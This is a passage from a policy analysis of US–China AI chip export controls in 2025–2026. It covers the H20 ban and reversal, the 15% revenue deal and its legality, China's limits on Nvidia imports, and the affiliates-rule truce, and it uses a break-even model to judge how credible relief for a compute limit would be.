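Exporters had 120 days to prepare, until May 15, but on May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justifies the decision by saying the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The rule would also have required licences worldwide for Nvidia's main data-centre products. Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $39.1 billion, at home and abroad,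 in the quarter that ended in April.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told his enforcement staff to ignore the rule, but the announcement did not repeal it. BIS promised to publish a formal rescission and a replacement later. Until it did, companies were relying on non-enforcement, the least secure form of relief. In its annual report of February 2026, Nvidia still described the replacement's scope and timing as uncertain.

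The new administration rescinded its predecessor's main chip policy within four months of taking office. Any relief that a president grants China in his last weeks would be just as vulnerable to reversal. On the day of the rescission, BIS also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting US chips train Chinese AI models, so the move was not a concession to Beijing.

### The April ban on the H20

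Because the H20 fell below the 2023 limits, Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until April 9, 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one. According to the company filing that TipRanks reproduced, the government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. On April 14, officials added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future".

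The notice also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, which matters especially when a finished model is answering users. Interconnect bandwidth is the connection speed that BIS had dropped from its test 18 months earlier. Nvidia therefore lost the sales under a standard that BIS had not published, even though it had met the published limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the restrictions also extended to AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308.

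Nvidia first expected the ban to cost it $5.5 billion in unsold stock and orders it could not cancel. Nvidia (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion in its quarterly results. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the ban, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter. Few customers elsewhere wanted a chip made for China, although Nvidia later sold about $650 million of H20s to one buyer outside the country.

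### Chip-design software, May to July

In May BIS restricted exports to China of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together hold more than 70% of the Chinese EDA market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Siemens received a letter dated May 23. Synopsys received one on May 29 and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025).

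Cadence disclosed in a public filing that it needed a licence whenever a party to a sale was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere, because BIS saw an unacceptable risk of military use. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) called it novel for an is-informed letter to treat a whole country as the risk, though the 2022 letter to Nvidia had also covered all of China. Software already installed in China kept working, but the suppliers could not update, patch or otherwise service it. The law firm said BIS might withdraw the letters if relations with China improved.

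BIS withdrew them on July 2, again by letter and with immediate effect. The restriction had lasted 40 days for Siemens and 34 for Synopsys. In its statement that day, Synopsys (2025) gave no reason for the change. The consultancy Trivium China (2025) thought the ban had looked like a tactic to force progress in trade talks, because keeping it would have been so disruptive.

Some of the damage outlasted the ban. Synopsys missed its sales estimates in September. According to Reuters, its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, blamed this partly on the restrictions, which he said had disrupted new chip designs in China, and partly on problems at a large manufacturing customer. A design team that loses technical support halfway through a project has good reason to look for a Chinese supplier, even if the American one returns five weeks later.

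### The July reversal and the rare-earth magnets

China's main leverage in these talks was its control of rare earths and the strong magnets made from them. On April 4, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and related magnets, and American manufacturers were soon running short of supplies.

In June US officials denied that they were trading chips for magnets. "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate subcommittee, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). As evidence, he pointed out that the administration had just restricted the H20. Kessler told a House committee on June 12 that BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy. But two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025) that once China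 delivered rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures".

On July 14 Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences for the H20. Lutnick explained the next day, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," according to The Japan Times. Bessent now called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where the two governments had held talks in May and June. Asked again about a quid pro quo, he described "a mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) records both of Bessent's remarks.

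Officials also gave reasons unrelated to magnets. Bessent suggested that Huawei already had an equivalent chip, so a ban would only hurt Nvidia. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the H20 "heavily deprecated". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days before the announcement, and the New York Times reported that Trump had decided by the end of the meeting.

A government can restrict a chip for security reasons and later decide that something else matters more. Bessent's statements are harder to reconcile. In June he cited the H20 ban as proof that chips were not for sale, but in July he described it as a bargaining tool. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks argued that the administration had misled the public about its motives in either April or July. Both were political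 opponents of Trump, but the contradiction they identified appears in the officials' own statements.

### The 15% arrangement

In July Nvidia had an assurance but no licences, and officials began reviewing its applications only late that month. On August 11 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. He had told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something," and had first asked for 20%.

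Lawyers and other career staff at BIS learned of the deal from the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). A BIS official noted that the licences did not make payment a condition. Nvidia would therefore not obviously breach its licence by refusing to pay, although BIS could revoke the licence anyway.

Without the ban, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that the government's share would have been $1.1 billion. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Bessent called the deal a "beta test" that other industries might follow. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst at the Futurum Group, and others told Fortune (2025) that it looked more like a one-off product of the trade talks.

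Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, objected that agencies would now issue harmful licences "because they want the cash". That incentive might look useful to Beijing, since a government that earns money from chip sales has a reason to let them continue. But it would be a weak reason, because payments of $1.1 billion a quarter would be less than a thousandth of federal revenue.

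### Whether the government could charge for a licence

ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under Biden, thought this left the legal basis for the payments unclear, even if they were side deals. The government could answer that it had charged nothing for considering the applications and that the companies had agreed separately to share their revenue. No court seems to have interpreted the ban on fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). That report analysed the 25% charge that later replaced the 15% arrangement.

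The Constitution also forbids the federal government to tax goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied this clause to taxes that burden exports indirectly, such as those on shipping documents and on insurance for exported cargo. The Court allows general taxes that also fall on exporters, such as a tax on all corporate income, and fees that pay for a government service. The 15% payment resembled neither, because it applied only to sales in China and rose with the value of the chips rather than the cost of reviewing an application.

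The best defence of the charge is that the H20 may never be an article "exported from any State", because Nvidia's manufacturer makes it in Taiwan and can ship it from there. *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises this point. It also considers the argument that the charge is on revenue, not on exports, but doubts that courts would accept it. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, concedes that the Supreme Court has not settled whether the Export Clause reaches goods that leave from a foreign port.

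Vivian Dong, a lawyer at a group that litigates over technology safety, argues that the payment is a tax Congress never approved, wherever the chips are. Only Congress can impose taxes. An agency may recover the cost of a service if Congress lets it, but Trump described the payment as money for the country. This argument and the one based on ECRA look stronger than the one based on the export clause, at least for chips shipped from Taiwan.

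Someone would have to sue before a court could strike down the charge. Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, and the government could refuse their licences if the charge were struck down. ECRA also rules out the usual grounds for challenging an agency. Dong thinks a claim could still succeed because BIS would be violating a specific and clear prohibition, which earlier challengers of BIS could not show. She suggests that competing chipmakers, American customers facing higher prices, or states losing tax revenue could bring the case. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in January 2026 over the later charge, but they asked only to see company records.

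The dispute adds a risk for Chinese buyers. If a judge ruled that the government could not charge for licences, it would not have to issue them for free.

### How much the government collected

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that by August 27 the company had received licences for some Chinese customers but had shipped nothing under them. She thought Nvidia could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased. Beijing was by then discouraging purchases, and those sales did not happen. By the end of its financial year in January 2026, Nvidia had earned about $60 million under the August licences, less than 1% of what it would have sold in one quarter without the ban.

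A 15% share of $60 million would give the government $9 million. Nvidia's annual report says officials "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% or more, but that the government never published a regulation requiring it. The report records no payment. Any money from AMD would be separate.

### Three readings of the same months

The order of events helps in judging what Beijing could reasonably have concluded.

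| Date in 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April 4 | Restricts rare earths and magnets | |
| April 9 | | Requires a licence for the H20 |
| May 12 | Agrees in Geneva to suspend its recent non-tariff measures | Agrees in Geneva to cut tariffs |
| May 13 | | Issues guidance against Huawei's AI chips |
| May 23–29 | | Restricts chip-design software |
| June | Agrees in London to ease rare-earth exports | Agrees in London to lift some export controls |
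| July 2 | | Withdraws the software restrictions |
| July 14 | | Assures Nvidia of H20 licences |
| August 11 | | Confirms the 15% payment |

On one reading, these swings make American promises worthless. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks came close to saying so when they warned that Washington now seemed ready to backtrack on any policy if "the right corporate leader" applied pressure. The Perry World House judgement that Beijing already expects a cut-off at any time also supports this reading.

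The dates support this only in part. The April ban broke no promise to Beijing, because Washington had made none about the H20. The May measures look worse. Washington issued the guidance on Huawei's chips a day after the Geneva truce and sent the first software letter ten days after that. China's commerce ministry cited both measures when it accused the United States of undermining the truce. But the published Geneva terms did not mention US export controls, and Washington complained in turn that China was holding back rare earths. After London, the US government did what Lutnick had promised, lifting the software controls within a week of his interview and starting to issue H20 licences within about six weeks.

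In July, Lutnick, Bessent and Sacks gave a more flattering account, in which Washington grants relief when it gets something in return. The timing fits, since both reversals followed the London deal. But the relief only undid restrictions that were less than four months old, and it did not fully undo those on chips. Chinese companies could buy an H20 without a licence in March, but by August only selected customers could buy one, and Trump had added a payment that was not part of the deal with Beijing as officials had described it in July. He said he might consider allowing a weakened Blackwell chip, but the controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in place.

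Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, drew a different lesson, writing that China had tried for more than 40 years to make US export controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded." Krishnamoorthi and Meeks also called the Chinese Communist Party the clear winner of the round. On this reading, Beijing learned that pressure works better than concessions.

The dates fit Padilla's reading best. China restricted rare earths before the United States restricted the H20, and in London it gave up its own recent restriction and accepted no new limit on its technology. Its leaders did not publicly treat the H20 reversal as a favour. A foreign ministry spokesperson responded on July 15 by condemning attempts to "blockade and keep down China". Huang's lobbying weakens the case somewhat, because Trump might have reopened H20 sales even without a magnet shortage. But lobbying cannot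 easily explain the software reversal, which came before Huang met Trump and which Lutnick had linked in advance, at least in general terms, to rare-earth deliveries.

Padilla's reading and the officials' account describe the same exchange, but they differ in a way that matters for a compute limit. China could tighten rare-earth exports again if the United States withdrew its relief, so it kept its leverage after the deal. If China accepted a compute limit, it would give up capacity that it could not quickly restore, and American factories would not suffer if the deal collapsed. The reversals of 2025 therefore give Beijing some reason to expect relief in exchange for magnets, but very little reason to expect it in exchange for limiting compute.

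## Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia purchases, July 2025–2026

Chinese regulators began discouraging purchases of the H20 within weeks of Washington's July 2025 promise to license it. When the United States approved the stronger H200, the regulators blocked that chip too, then let small batches through. In a compute deal, a firmer American promise might change Beijing's mind if it is refusing the chips because it expects Washington to cut them off, but would do much less if it is reserving the market for Huawei.

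Chinese officials have explained little of this in public. Apart from announcing a security complaint about the H20 and an antitrust finding against Nvidia, they have made only general statements. Almost everything known about their instructions to buyers comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

### The security complaint

On July 21, 2025, a week after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain "backdoors" that could let a manufacturer control a device or copy its data. It suggested that people whose jobs involve secrets use domestic chips.

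Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's statement, which relied on US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and on unnamed American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, confirms that the CAC asked the company for an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control.

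The CAC did not identify a specific flaw in the H20, but a bill in Congress would have required location verification for advanced AI chips. The White House's AI Action Plan, released the week before the summons, also recommended exploring it. Reporting a chip's location is different from switching it off, but a Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that once Washington could locate chips, it would ask for a way to disable them.

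A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a far bigger threat. In 2023 the CAC put the American memory-chip maker Micron through such a review and failed it in less than two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

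### Instructions to buyers in 2025

By mid-August, Chinese authorities had sent notices about the H20 to a range of companies, according to people quoted in a Bloomberg story that Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished. The notices discouraged use of the chip, most strongly for government and national security work, but did not ban it. In some notices, the authorities asked companies why they bought H20s instead of Chinese chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found security problems.

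Commerce Secretary Lutnick had made it easier for Chinese regulators to argue against buying Nvidia chips. In July 2025 he told CNBC that the United States did not sell China even its third-best chips, and wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted in TipRanks' *China moves to restrict sales of Nvidia H20 after Lutnick's remarks*. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found this "insulting". According to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry then pushed harder for domestic chips.

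Lutnick's remarks probably did not cause the policy, though. A source close to the regulators, quoted by Fudzilla, said the remarks gave them "one more reason" to promote Chinese chips. Officials had already urged companies to choose domestic chips over the H20 in 2024. That year the planning agency introduced energy-efficiency rules that technically barred new H20 installations, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. Both moves came before Washington banned the H20 in April 2025. Not all of the government shared the regulators' hostility. Other ministries welcomed Huang when he visited that July, TechCentral.ie noted.

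In September the CAC told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders for it, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed the workstation chip to stay below the US limits. The Financial Times initially reported an order covering "all" Nvidia AI chips but later removed the word, according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

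The order may not have cost Nvidia much. Several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands of the chips, but Free Malaysia Today's *China tells tech firms to stop buying Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025) described demand as lukewarm. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, says one reason was that Chinese companies thought the chip cost too much for its performance.

Enforcement tightened in the autumn. The Financial Times reported in October that customs officers were inspecting chip shipments at major ports to make sure companies followed the guidance. In November Reuters reported that state-funded data centres less than 30% complete had to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. The 30% threshold makes practical sense because redesigning a data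 centre around Huawei's chips costs much less early in construction than after it is finished.

### Blocks, approvals and quotas for the H200

In January 2026, the same week Washington formally approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the chip could not enter China. Officials also told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. One source described the instruction as "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons. They were already discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development.

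Two weeks later Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. Reports of the terms conflict. Reuters' sources said officials were still deciding on the conditions, and one said they were too restrictive for companies to place orders. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported that companies had to buy Nvidia and Chinese chips in a 70:30 ratio. If the ratio applied to the number of chips, companies buying 400,000 H200s would also have had to buy about 171,000 Chinese chips.

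The approvals produced no revenue for months, only partly because of Beijing. In early February, Nvidia had not yet accepted Washington's proposed rules for checking its Chinese customers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). But in May, Nvidia's Colette Kress said the company did not know whether China would allow any imports.

Beijing relaxed its position a little in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000, under half the number reported in January, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington said only that China's position had been consistent and that it opposed the "weaponisation" of technological issues.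 A few days later, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted the rest to stay outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators let companies send chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. But the city lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

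Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, in a story AsiaOne republished as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the reported price of $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales for the quarter that had just ended were only $2.4 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the chips as sold, or the sources may have exaggerated.

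The evidence of a shortage on the mainland is more consistent. One source told Reuters that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over three million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Kwon found that a company listed in Shenzhen had publicly disclosed an order for 20,000 of the cards.

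### Distrust, surveillance, protection or bargaining

Each of the likely motives would lead Beijing to behave somewhat differently.

| Main motive | What Beijing would probably do |
|---|---|
| Fear that Washington will stop sales | Import as many chips as possible while it can, and build up Chinese suppliers |
| Fear of tracking or remote shutdown | Keep American chips out of sensitive work, even in a shortage |
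| Protection of Chinese chipmakers | Admit American chips only where Chinese ones fall short |
| Bargaining for better chips | Refuse weak chips until Washington offers stronger ones |

Fear of a cut-off does not by itself explain Beijing's refusal. Chips keep working after sales stop, so a government expecting an embargo next year should want a large delivery this year. Beijing instead left H200s in Hong Kong while mainland companies were short of them.

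Distrust can still lead Beijing to refuse Nvidia's chips, though indirectly. Every Nvidia purchase deprives Huawei of revenue and experience, and keeps Chinese programmers using CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. The more they rely on CUDA, the more damage a later cut-off would do. Rhodium Group describes Beijing's governing principle as never leaving the country's security and economic stability at the mercy of its main adversary.

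Some US officials argued that the United States should keep China's AI industry dependent on weaker American chips and technology for as long as possible, to deprive Huawei of customers and know-how. If this worked, each year of relief would lengthen China's recovery time, *k*, in the break-even calculation. Chinese leaders who believed Lutnick would therefore have reason to see the relief itself as a danger, even if Washington had no immediate plan to withdraw it.

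Fear of tracking or remote shutdown could explain why the August 2025 notices were strictest about government and security work. Beijing had earlier placed similar restrictions on Tesla cars and iPhones at sensitive sites. The fear also makes relief less valuable to Beijing, because a remote shutdown would stop chips that China had already paid for and received. But it does not explain the ratio reported in 2026, since buying 30 Chinese chips does not make 70 Nvidia chips any safer.

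The Information reported in July 2026 that Beijing would allow H200s for training models but wanted companies to use Chinese chips where possible for inference (running finished models). This division could limit the harm from a shutdown, because users depend on inference every day. It also fits the abilities of Chinese chips, which are less suited to large-scale training.

The evidence that Beijing was protecting its own chipmakers is stronger. Huawei had chips that rivalled the H20, but the H200 was roughly six times as powerful as the H20 and well ahead of any Chinese chip. Beijing largely shut out the H20 and made exceptions for the H200, although BIS could revoke a licence for either just as quickly. The easing in July 2026 followed the same pattern. Companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, and Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer quoted in *Game-changer?*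 (Feng, 2026), thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Demand for computing power had grown since January, while American licences had become no harder to revoke.

This comparison does not rule out distrust, because a government that feared a cut-off might also take more risk for a much better chip. Narrow protectionism does not easily explain why Beijing let in so few H200s. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at RAND, suggested in August 2025 that Beijing was creating "a captive market" large enough to absorb everything Huawei could make, while letting companies buy H20s to meet the remaining demand. If that had been the whole policy, Beijing would have admitted far more H200s during the 2026 shortage, because Chinese chipmakers were already selling all they could produce and would have lost few sales. Beijing seems to have also been protecting future sales of chips from factories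 that those companies had yet to build.

Bargaining is the least supported explanation for Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia purchases. Rhodium Group pointed out that if Washington allowed better chips as Huawei improved, Beijing could win further relief by backing Huawei. The order of events fits this explanation, since Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in August 2025 and Trump offered the better H200 in December. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) also linked the January approvals to warmer relations before a planned visit by Trump. But Beijing blocked the H200 when it came, and China's commerce ministry had denied asking for the H20. Chinese negotiators have reportedly sought design software and memory, which would instead help China make its own chips.

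Beijing's refusal is therefore weak evidence that it distrusts American promises. Its wish to protect Chinese chipmakers best explains which chips it admitted, but distrust is one reason it wants to protect them. A durable American promise would weaken the security argument for favouring Huawei, but Chinese chipmakers would still have a commercial interest in protection because they would lose business if Beijing opened the market.

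### How a lower value changes the bargain

The value *v* in the break-even calculation is the relief's worth to Beijing, which can be much less than what Alibaba would pay for it. Biden administration officials estimated that without the H20, Chinese companies would pay three to six times as much to run advanced models. Beijing was willing to give up much of that saving for greater self-reliance.

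If Beijing's import rules reduced the benefit in the original example from 10 a year to 7, relief would have to last more than 18 years instead of 4.5. If the benefit fell to 6, the yearly cost of the limit, no duration would be enough. A reduction of this size is plausible, because by August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent had received about a tenth of the H200s that Washington had cleared them to buy.

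A compute limit could make Beijing even more protective of Chinese chipmakers. An imported H200 adds to what Huawei can supply during a shortage, but under a binding cap on total computing power, it would use up part of the allowance and could displace an order for Chinese chips. Nvidia's chips would still save electricity and programming time. A cap set well above China's own production would leave room for both, though it would restrain China less and so be less useful to Washington.

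Beijing might admit more American chips if it believed relief would last, so credibility could raise *v* as well as *L*. Beijing would probably change course slowly, after years of telling companies to buy Chinese chips. Relief on memory or design software would avoid the conflict with Chinese chipmakers and could be worth more to Beijing from the start. But Washington has more reason to refuse it, because it would help Huawei produce chips that compete with Nvidia's. Such relief would also be no safer from revocation, as the software ban of May 2025 showed.

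## The suspended affiliates rule and the trade truce, September 2025–January 2027

In November 2025 China obtained more formal relief than the H20 licences. BIS suspended its new affiliates rule, which extended US restrictions to companies owned by listed firms, and in return China suspended new controls on rare earths. Both suspensions were for a year, and in November 2026 the two governments renewed them for only two months. The exchange did not ease the controls on AI chips, but it shows how US export-control relief works when both sides openly trade for it.

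### How ownership became enough

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions covered a listed company and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until BIS listed the subsidiary too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this route on September 29. Its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically applies the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed firms hold at least 50%, directly or through other companies. BIS adds together the stakes of different listed owners.

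In a BIS example, Companies A and B are both on the Entity List. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%, so listed firms own half of C and the rule covers it. If A faces a presumption of denial and B only case-by-case review, officials apply the stricter standard to C. C owns half of Company D, so the rule also covers D, although A and B together have only a 25% economic interest in it.

BIS applied this test to every current and future entry on the Entity List, so the rule covered companies that officials had never named. In June, Kharon, a firm that analyses sanctions risks, had found that most of the subsidiaries such a rule would probably cover were in China or Russia. Thousands more were elsewhere, many in Western and Asian financial centres. A subsidiary could get an exemption only if the interagency committee that runs the list agreed unanimously.

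Sellers now had to find out who owned their customers, and BIS could penalise them even for honest mistakes. A seller that could not establish ownership had to resolve the doubt or obtain a licence before shipping. The rule took effect on the day BIS filed it, although a temporary licence let some transactions continue for 60 days. BIS later estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. That figure probably understates the rule's effect, because a seller expecting a refusal would often drop the customer instead of applying.

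### China's answer on October 9

Ten days later, China's commerce ministry announced its broadest rare-earth controls so far. It had required licences for seven rare earths since April, and now added five more, along with processing equipment and some battery materials. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a ministry spokesman presented the measures as a response to both the US affiliates rule and the risk of diversion. Officials are unlikely to have drafted six detailed notices in ten days, so Beijing had probably prepared the controls earlier and used the US rule as the occasion to announce them.

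MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), the notice with the widest reach, copied American methods. It required even foreign exporters to get Chinese approval for certain goods made outside China, including chip and AI components, if the goods contained traces of some Chinese rare earths. The ministry also adopted its own 50% ownership test, according to *China tightens export controls on rare earths* by the law firm CMS. It would review applications involving advanced chips case by case, and Geopolitechs observed that the technical thresholds were almost identical to those in US controls on China.

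### The exchange at Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. That day, Bessent told Fox Business that Washington would suspend the affiliates rule for a year "in return for" China suspending its rare-earth licensing. In June he had denied trading chips for rare earths, but he now openly described a trade involving export controls. China's commerce ministry announced the same exchange. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted that the news had come from the Treasury secretary, not from BIS, which had written the rule.

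The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out a much larger package. The United States would cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspend port fees on Chinese shipping. China would buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year for the next three years and end its investigations of US chip companies. The list of American actions does not mention AI chips, so the H200 approval that Trump announced in December was separate from the truce.

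The two governments described the rare-earth terms differently. The White House claimed that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls, partly by issuing general licences to American users and their suppliers. In the Chinese statement that Kharon quoted, Beijing promised only to suspend the measures of October 9, and Kharon pointed out that the April restrictions seemed to remain. Kissinger's and Jackson's accounts of Soviet emigration had differed in a similar way in 1974. This time the deal still took effect, but the difference gave both governments grounds for complaint later.

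### A restriction that returns by default

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out its part through a "stay", a temporary halt to a rule's legal effect. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the affiliates rule from the Export Administration Regulations on November 10, 2025, and included amendments that would restore it on November 10, 2026, with effect "extending indefinitely". The restriction would therefore return without any further decision. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned clients that the licence requirements would "snap back into place" unless BIS extended the stay.

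BIS did not mention China, rare earths or the Busan deal when it explained the stay. It committed only to keep evaluating US security and foreign policy interests while the rule was suspended. Complying with the deal therefore gave China no legal claim to the relief. BIS could have ended the stay early by issuing another notice, without having to consult the public or show that China had broken the deal.

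The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the extension on November 5, 2026, four days before the suspension ran out. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moves the suspension's end date to January 10, 2027, and leaves the rule itself in place. BIS did not explain why it chose two months. It also left the public comments on the original rule for "future, subsequent rulemakings", so the rule could eventually return in a different form. Bessent had announced the extension on September 23, but until BIS filed the notice, the rule was still legally due to return on November 10.

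### China's matching extensions

China announced most of its own extensions on November 9, a day before its suspensions were due to end. The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) lists measures on tariffs, minerals, shipping and individual American companies. People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported a further extension on November 24, covering gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use. That suspension ends 17 days after the others because its first term ran to November 27, 2026.

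| Suspended measure | Current end of suspension | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | January 10, 2027 | Restrictions on companies named on the Entity List |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths and battery materials | January 10, 2027 | Licensing of seven other rare earths |
| China's export ban on 16 US entities | January 10, 2027 | Exporters must apply for licences |
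| China's restrictions on 11 other US entities | January 10, 2027 | Chinese companies must apply for approval to trade with them |
| China's 24% additional tariff on US goods | January 10, 2027 | An additional tariff of 10% |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | January 27, 2027 | A ban on sales to US military users |

Some of these suspensions only partly lift the restrictions. While the ban on the 16 entities is suspended, Chinese exporters must still apply to the commerce ministry to supply them with "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications, and the ministry will license applications that meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) describes a similar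 procedure for the other group. The ministry could therefore hold back supplies without formally ending either suspension, much as BIS can leave licence applications undecided. The truce never covered the ban on sales to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) made clear.

### Why the truce has held

By early December 2026 the truce had lasted nearly 13 months. Each government had suspended restrictions that it could restore by publishing a notice, and neither had dismantled anything that would take years to rebuild. China's recovery time in the break-even calculation, *k*, was therefore close to zero. The condition *vL* > *c*(*L* + *k*) then reduces to *v* > *c*, which doesn't depend on the duration of relief, *L*, so a suspension that is worthwhile for a year is also worthwhile for two months.

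Each side could also answer a breach quickly and in kind, because the obligations were so similar. BIS could bring back the affiliates rule, and China could bring back controls that threatened manufacturers well beyond the United States. The short terms limited what each could lose if the other broke its word.

Diplomacy probably helped too, since Trump and Xi met several times in 2026 and neither had much reason to let the truce collapse just before a summit. The suspended measures would also have hurt each country's own companies. American exporters would have lost customers under the affiliates rule, and Chinese suppliers would have lost sales under the rare-earth controls. One year and one renewal are too little evidence to tell how much each of these causes mattered.

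Short terms would be much harder for China to tolerate under a compute limit, because *k* would then be several years.

### Complaints that the other side broke the spirit of the deal

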